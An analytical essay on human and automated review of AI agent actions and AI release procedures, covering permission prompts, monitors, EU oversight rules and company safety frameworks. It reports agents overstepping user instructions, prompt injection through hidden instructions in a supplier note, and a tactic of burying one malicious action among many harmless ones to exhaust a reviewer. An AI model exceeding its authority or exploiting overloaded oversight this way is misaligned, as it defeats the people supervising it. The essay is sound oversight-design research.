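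The developer Simon Willison accepted that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe. But Willison (2026) pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the check would still have let 11% of the planted commands through. Willison was more worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. An outside firm hired by Anthropic had made 720 such attacks on three Claude models with the check switched on, and none succeeded. This is little evidence of the check's own effect, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

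An automated check can also refer suspicious actions to a person instead of blocking them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. In one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unauthorised ones, to the participant. Participants in this group blocked 54% of the unauthorised actions, while people who decided on all 18 actions themselves blocked 60%.

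The check is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that the check does not guarantee safety. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Ten harmful actions among 10,000

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful. For human review, the table uses the testers' detection rate and ordinary users' 3% refusal rate. For the automated check, it uses the earlier rates of 17% missed and 0.4% wrongly blocked.

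| | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions that go ahead | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 1.4 | 8.6 | About 299 |
| Automated check | 8.3 | 1.7 | About 40 |

The figures for the check come from two multiplications:

harmful actions blocked = 10 × 83% = 8.3

harmless actions blocked = 9,990 × 0.4% ≈ 40

Only about one in six of the actions the check blocks is harmful. It wrongly blocks very few of the actions it screens, but harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that these few errors make up most of its blocks. Many of the 299 human refusals would not be mistakes, because users also refuse harmless commands when they want the agent to do something differently.

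These rates come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. The 13.6% comes from paid testers and planted commands, the 3% from ordinary users, and the 17% and 0.4% from Anthropic's staff. The ten harmful actions are invented, and nobody knows how common such actions are in practice.

Greater use could cancel the benefit. Under the example's assumptions, human review lets through about five times as many harmful actions as the check does. If users stop watching and their agents take more than five times as many actions, the total number of harmful actions that go ahead will rise. Anthropic presents longer unattended work as one of the check's main advantages.

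### Fatigue and habituation

Fatigue is the usual explanation for careless approvals, the idea being that making decisions tires people, so they decide worse as they go on. The strongest evidence against this as a general rule comes from a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently callers need care. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) fixed their hypotheses and methods before they received data on 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, and found no evidence of decision fatigue (*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*).

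Their main tests used smaller groups of calls that allowed a fair comparison. In the afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just started, in an order that was close to random. The nurses near the end of their shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, compared with just over half an hour and about four calls for the others. Andersson and colleagues expected tired nurses to fall back on their own most common rating, and to choose higher ratings to be safe. They found no meaningful difference in either respect between the two groups, or between calls just before and just after a break. In each of the four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the expected effect.

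In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about eight in the morning and 19.3% at about six in the evening. This rise is not reliable evidence of fatigue, because different patients probably call at different times, partly because local clinics close. Studies that use time of day as a measure of fatigue can easily mistake a change in who is calling for an effect of fatigue.

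Other research does report fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles. In one study, which used 605,835 earnings forecasts, financial analysts became less accurate after issuing many forecasts in a day. Andersson and colleagues object that few studies in this field fixed their methods in advance, so researchers could choose whichever comparison showed an effect.

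The nurses' work also differed from approving commands. A typical call was a conversation lasting six to seven minutes. About 16% of rated calls received the highest rating, so nurses were used to serious cases. The study measured changes in ratings, not mistakes. Its results cast doubt on a general law of fatigue, but they don't rule out that people stop reading after 50 nearly identical prompts.

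That would be closer to habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that repeats without consequence. Unlike a tired reviewer, a habituated one may go on ignoring the prompts after a good night's sleep. About a third of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which suggests habituation more than tiredness. Users also get little of the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition, because approving a harmless command without reading it turns out just as well as approving it after studying it carefully.

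Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue and habituation during the session cannot explain most of the misses. At most, they explain the later fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%. Testers may, however, have already formed a habit of approving commands in their ordinary work.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on this and related problems. People who supervise a usually reliable system watch it less closely, lose track of what it is doing and get less practice at the work themselves. This leaves them poorly prepared for the rare times they need to step in. Experts are affected too, especially when they work slightly outside their field,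 as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

The explanation is plausible for coding agents, because a user who has watched an agent complete 50 steps correctly has some reason to trust the next one. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool or company they trusted. But Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position, and much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation. None of the experiments on permission prompts described here compared an agent's requests with the same requests from a human colleague, so they don't show whether people defer to machines in particular. Users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, which counts against general deference because the plans and commands come from the same agent.

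### Prompts that do not show consequences

A careful reviewer can approve a harmful action if the approval request leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file.

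Hossain and colleagues showed four kinds of prompt to 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person answered 12 requests, six of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
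| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Showing people more information seems to have helped a great deal. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it may not have helped at all. Volunteers who saw the best prompt still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and took twice as long as those who saw the shortest one.

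Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files or having weaknesses that would let them do so. Approval prompts that showed commands instead of their effects contributed to the problem in 31 reports, and blanket approval, where the user had switched the prompts off, contributed in 80. Like accident inquiries, these reports cannot show how often either practice leads to harm.

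Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen them. The user can then judge the result instead of predicting it from a command. This works for edits and deletions, but it cannot undo the reading of a password, so the system still asks the user for permission before the agent opens sensitive files.

Better prompts would probably have made less difference in Anthropic's experiment. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a professional who read them should have seen that, so most of the testers who approved them had probably not read them closely.

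Some requests have no agreed answer, however well the prompt describes them. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people independently judged whether an agent had authority for each of 106 proposed changes in simulated office tasks, and reached no clear majority on 28. Both the testers and the automated check would have done worse on cases like these, and it would have been harder to say what counted as a mistake.

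### When harmful requests are rare

People may also overlook harmful requests because they hardly ever meet one. The three experiments differ widely in how often a harmful or unauthorised request appeared:

| Experiment | Harmful or unauthorised requests | Share that people blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, shortest prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

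People blocked a much larger share in the two experiments where such requests were common. This would be expected if rarity matters, because someone who has just refused two requests will read the third more carefully. But the participants, tasks and types of harm also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Yan's results also depend on what counts as harm. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action themselves, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as unauthorised but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of unauthorised actions.

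The rarity of dangerous commands fits Anthropic's results better than fatigue does. Testers had no reason to expect a dangerous command, which can explain why they missed so many even at the start. Researchers could test this directly by planting harmful commands at random positions and varying only how many each person receives.

If rarity is the main cause, approving without reading may be a reasonable response to each individual prompt. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the prompt that showed consequences took about 17 seconds longer than the shortest one. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who spends those extra 17 seconds on every request will spend

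1,000 × 17 seconds ≈ 4.7 hours

for each harmful request that appears, and will still approve some of them. That is a good use of time if the agent could delete a company's customer records, but a poor one if it could only spoil a file that the user can restore in a minute.

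## Designing review procedures for AI systems

The largest AI companies have written procedures for release review, and European law will require human oversight of some AI systems from late 2027. Neither the procedures nor the law settles practical questions such as how many requests one person should handle or what happens when a deadline passes.

### Written procedures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

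OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open new routes. OpenAI may not release a model with a High capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model with a Critical capability needs such safeguards during development too, even if nobody plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's safety leaders, examines the safeguards and recommends approval, further tests or stronger protection to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

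In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company was already rewriting its safety framework by then (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

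Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to produce a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and its riskiest internal ones. Staff experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

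The main exception applies when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

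Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The April 2026 version added a section on governance. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this section thin and objects that Google still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

That objection applies to some degree to all three companies, because each judges its own product under rules it wrote. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that outsiders ultimately have to trust a company that can change its rules at any time. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, though some of the changes made the policy stricter. A change in April lets the trust request an outside review and requires it to approve the reviewers.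 Some outside obligations now exist too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document that links its practices to California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice.

### The EU's human-oversight duty

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as a duty to ensure that supervisors can notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene or override the system. The duty has not yet started. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

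Most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk category. Even where the duty applies, a company could satisfy much of it on paper by giving someone a stop button. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks list what supervisors must be able to do without considering whether people can realistically do it at every decision.

### Evidence from AI and evidence by analogy

Researchers have tested only a few of the design choices on AI systems. The evidence for the rest comes from company practice or from cases in other fields.

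| Design choice | Evidence from AI | Evidence from other fields | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans or single actions | Rejection rates, but no detection rates for plans | None directly comparable | AI, but weak |
| Requests per reviewer | Experiments with approval prompts, and a simulation | Nurses' telephone calls | AI |
| Review of AI-written code | One company's records | Surveys of software teams | Both |
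| What happens when time runs out | Company rules without measured results | Drug approvals | Analogy |
| Burden of proof | Company rules and one flawed release | Challenger | Analogy |
| Power to stop a release | One model that OpenAI withheld | Challenger and the 737 MAX | Analogy |
| Dissent | OpenAI's April 2025 update | Challenger and the 737 MAX | Both |
| Protected time and embedded assessors | Arrangements a few weeks old | Drug approvals and the 737 MAX | Analogy |
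| Staged release and later review | OpenAI's withdrawal of an update | Drug approvals and Punjab | Both |
| Planted test cases | Anthropic's experiment | Airport security | AI |

### Plans or single actions

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, though this does not show that they catch more harm when reviewing plans. Users see a plan early enough to point out that the agent has misunderstood the task, but have little opportunity to do so when asked about a single command. They can also spend more time reviewing one plan than they could on each of 50 commands.

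But an agent can depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed the agent would follow its plan. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the agent encountered the hidden instructions only after it started work, so even a perfect review of the original plan would have missed them.

A sensible arrangement would therefore have a person approve the plan and an automated check compare each action with it. The check would refer any action that goes beyond the plan or cannot be undone to the person. This takes computing time as well as attention, and the check may be wrong about what the user agreed to, as Claude Code's has been. Nobody appears to have planted the same harmful step in both plans and prompts to compare how often each review catches it, so the case for combining them is still an inference.

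### How many requests reach a person

Review capacity is easy to calculate. Someone with six hours a day for reviewing has:

5 requests: 360 minutes ÷ 5 = 72 minutes each

500 requests: 21,600 seconds ÷ 500 ≈ 43 seconds each

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds on even the clearest prompt. A reviewer with 500 requests has little more time than that for each one, and no time for breaks. If each request needed five minutes, 500 would take almost 42 hours, or seven working days for one reviewer.

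Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses the same contrast between five and 500 requests to argue that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. His simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of *C* requests. After that, the chance of catching a harmful action falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%:

reliability after *n* requests = the larger of 20% and 100% − 2% × (*n* − *C*)

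A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore 60% reliable after 45 requests. Turan combined this with an AI model's risk scores for 125 coding actions and varied how many went to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Harmful actions missed at that share | Harmful actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
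| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the simulated system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack needed about 100 harmless actions to succeed at all.

Turan says he assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it. His assumption about fresh reviewers is generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands at the start of a session. By his own labels, 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, a much higher share than in ordinary work. The result also depends on the order of the requests, because in the model a request can only make the reviewer less reliable on later ones. If the reviewer took the riskiest requests first, adding safer ones at the end could never increase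 the number of harmful actions missed. That order is hard to keep when an agent is waiting for an answer, but an organisation could at least put irreversible actions at the front of the queue.

A simpler calculation supports sending people fewer requests without assuming that they tire. Suppose that five of 500 requests are harmful. A person who reviews them all and catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, will block 0.7 on average. Now suppose that an automated check forwards only 20 requests, including four of the harmful ones, and lets the rest through. The person has 18 minutes for each and will do better overall by catching more than

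0.7 ÷ 4 ≈ 17%

of the harmful requests they see. One harmful request is certain to get through, which may be unacceptable if it could destroy something important. People may also not use the extra time. In Yan's experiment, participants who received ten requests blocked no larger a share of the unauthorised actions than those who received 18. Both loads were light, however, so the experiment says little about someone who receives hundreds.

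The problem will grow where agents work together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene.

### Reviewing code that AI writes

In a study by He and colleagues of a company with 802 developers, human review declined as output doubled, but engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes. This is a reason not to require close human review of every routine change, provided that automated tests are good and engineers can reverse mistakes. It does not justify reducing review of code that handles passwords or payments, where a flaw may go unnoticed for years.

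In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim analysed surveys of people who built and operated software before AI agents were in use. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or committee released changes less often and took longer to recover from failures, and their changes failed just as often as other teams'. The book recommends review by colleagues and automated tests instead. These findings are correlations, and a company might have added an outside approver because its systems were already fragile. Still, they resemble the result in Punjab, where an approver who knew little about the purchase mostly added delay.

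By contrast, the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that senior engineers at Amazon would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputes the report, so it is poor evidence of what the company does. Such a rule would be attractive because senior engineers know more about what a change might break, but it would give the fastest-growing workload to the smallest group of people. If one senior engineer reviews ten changes a week from each of five colleagues, and each review takes half an hour, reviewing will take 25 hours a week. If the colleagues' output doubles, it will take 50 hours. A rule limited to changes in critical systems would be easier to sustain.

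### When time runs out

Every review needs a rule for what happens if nobody decides by the deadline. OpenAI adopted one for suspicious activity by its models during training and testing. Fortune (2026) reports that new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern and pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's equivalent acts sooner. It ends the task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment, then alerts a person.

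Pausing is the safer default when an action could do lasting harm, because the action won't go ahead just because a reviewer is busy or absent. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could itself cause damage, and OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin. False alarms also take up staff time. If one alert in 100 is genuine and each alert takes 20 minutes to investigate, finding each genuine one will take about 33 hours of work.

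Drug approvals bunch just before the FDA's deadlines, and OpenAI's staff may likewise start closing alerts in the 29th minute, just before the time limit, to avoid stopping a colleague's work. The company could check for this by recording when staff close each alert and having someone else re-examine a sample of those closed near the limit.

Organisations can change deadlines for release review to suit the work. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month limit. Anthropic (2026) explains that the extra days produced better tests, and that the company extended the limit to six months to avoid rushing them. The extension was probably sensible, but a model can change a lot in six months. A company that lengthens the interval between routine evaluations needs a trigger for an early evaluation, such as an unexpected jump in ability.

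For low-stakes, reversible actions, an agent could go ahead if the time for approval runs out, and a person could check a sample of these actions later. Making the agent wait would mostly recreate the delays that officers in Punjab avoided.

### Who has to make the case

Before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof was reversed, and engineers were expected to show that launching was unsafe. A release procedure for an AI system can prevent this by stating in advance that the team proposing a release must make the case for it, and that the release must wait if the results are inconclusive.

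OpenAI applied a version of this rule after the attack on Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, on training runs that did not yet meet the new requirements. However long the improvements took, she said, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads." Researchers who want to resume their work therefore have a reason to fix the safeguards instead of arguing that nobody has proved them inadequate.

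According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The current policy recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument for safety at each dangerous level of capability, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic would still hold itself to the standard, delaying as needed, if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop a comparably capable model.

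This is a serious objection to putting the burden of proof on one company at a time. But accepting it makes the standard depend on what competitors are doing, which Anthropic admits it often will not know. Any developer could make the same argument, and all of them might then release models that none would have released alone. Requiring the board and the trust to approve such decisions is a partial safeguard. A law that applied to every developer would answer the objection better, and TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026) notes that AI companies have themselves asked for more government oversight of releases.

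No developer can prove that a model is safe in every use, so the review procedure has to define how much evidence is enough. Writing down the required tests and acceptable results before testing begins makes it harder to lower the standard when a launch date is near.

### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI the safety advisers recommend and the leadership decides, while Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. In both companies the final decision rests partly or wholly with people who also answer for commercial success. Giving more people the power to refuse would catch more dangerous models but also block more acceptable ones. Suppose that three people can each stop a release, that each recognises a dangerous model half the time, and that each wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently:

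dangerous models stopped = 1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88%

safe models stopped = 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Reviewers who read the same summary tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. A permanent veto can also let one person block a project for reasons unrelated to safety. One compromise is to let any senior safety reviewer hold a release for a fixed period, perhaps a week, while the company investigates the objection, as it would be required to do. Only a second group could make the hold permanent. This adapts the rule that Eisenhardt's fast companies used for ending arguments, so that a doubt about safety delays the release. Nobody appears to have tested it at an AI company.

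It is easier to refuse to release an AI model when less of the work on it would be wasted. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reported that the company hoped to use the same base model for later versions.

### Recording and answering dissent

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive colleagues' criticisms of a Risk Report along with the report itself, and the board and the trust receive both afterwards. Higher officials at NASA received nothing comparable before the Challenger launch. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously to a choice of recipients, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, so many people could recognise a misleading summary of it.

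However, the reporting channel covers only breaches of the rules. An employee who thinks that Anthropic followed its policy and still reached a dangerous conclusion has to rely on general feedback, which the policy does not require anyone to answer in writing. Boeing and the FAA also maintained that they had followed the rules, but the annual outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

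Barkett and colleagues propose a written answer to objections, which would fill most of this gap. The objector would write the concern in their own words, including any unease they could not yet measure, like that of OpenAI's testers in April 2025. A named manager would reply before the release, and the approver would read both. This takes time, and people may write less freely if they expect a court or a newspaper to see the file later. A company could limit each objection to a page and protect the people who raise them, but it cannot entirely remove the risk that they will hold back. The alternative is to let a manager summarise the objection, which is how Thiokol's disagreement was lost as managers reported upwards.

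### Protected time

Anthropic has begun setting aside time for safety work before it trains its next leading model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company would delay that training by at least six weeks. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and monitoring. Assigning people to this work matters as much as the delay, because a longer review achieves little if everyone keeps running the same tests.

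Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new leading model for research into making models more capable. Unlike a deadline, which penalises reviewers for finishing late, a fixed wait gives researchers no reason to hurry a review that takes less than 14 days. The wait also covers internal use, when an unsafe model might influence the training of its successors.

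Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If they are right, the delay would do little to slow the field, though Anthropic could still use the time to fix known weaknesses. The company chose the delay and can end it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* mentions that Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion, so investors may press for shorter delays in future. It is too early to know whether either period improves safety.

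### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work within a company and see much of what its employees see. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR such access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* explains that the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made a similar arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

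The 737 MAX case shows why reviewers need both access and independence. Under its rules for external review of its Risk Reports, Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and tries to avoid those whose income depends entirely on AI developers. But the reviewers still depend on Anthropic for access.

METR has shown some willingness to disagree in public. In November 2026 it said Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not fully judge the disagreement.

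Assessors at both companies can inform a decision but cannot block it. The formal external review of an Anthropic Risk Report may come after the decision. The chief executive approves the report before the board sees it. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board and have another 30 days to comment, so their comments can arrive 37 days after the board's copy. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier. Amodei goes further, according to Mathur, and proposes a law that would let regulators block both commercial releases and internal use.

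### Staged release, rollback and later review

A staged release lets a developer find problems while few people are exposed, but only if enough people use the model and someone measures the right thing. Suppose that a serious fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. The chance of seeing no example is:

in 100,000 conversations: (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 37%

in 1,000,000 conversations: less than 0.01%

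OpenAI's user trial of its flawed GPT-4o update measured the wrong thing, so the company had to restore an earlier version. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take back the copies people have downloaded, so the review before such a release has to be stricter.

The first stage also has to start before internal use, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on review before internal deployment, which suggests that the company now treats internal deployment as a separate decision.

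Anthropic's policy also requires it to revisit some decisions. When it has started using a risky model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable given new information. As with rushed drug approvals, a fresh team could concentrate on the most hurried decisions. However, a fault found months later may already have caused harm.

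### Planted test cases

Reviewers rarely learn which of their approvals were mistakes, but an organisation can test how well they catch harmful requests by planting some among the real ones. Airport security does the same by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Anthropic's experiment with its paid testers showed that this method is practical for coding agents.

An organisation can estimate a reviewer's detection rate more precisely by using more planted cases. If a reviewer catches 80% of 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 18 percentage points higher or lower. With 100 cases, the margin falls to about eight points. A reviewer who handles 500 requests a day, with one planted case in every 100, would see 100 planted cases in 20 working days.

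Planted cases may also keep people alert. If only one real request in 1,000 is harmful, this reviewer will see a real harmful request every two days but five planted ones each day. If people miss harmful requests mainly because they are rare, they should then catch a larger share of them. Researchers have not yet tested this with approval prompts, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases but still miss a real attack that looks different. The organisation would need to draw new cases from recent incidents and tell reviewers that some requests are planted. If it punished people for each miss, they might refuse too much to protect themselves, so it should also count the harmless requests they wrongly refuse.

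Release review involves too few decisions to measure anyone this way. A company could instead hide a known fault in a test model, or leave an important result out of a practice file, and see whether the reviewers notice. The exercise would show whether reviewers could recognise a bad model from the evidence the company normally provides, but it would take skilled people away from real reviews, perhaps for days.
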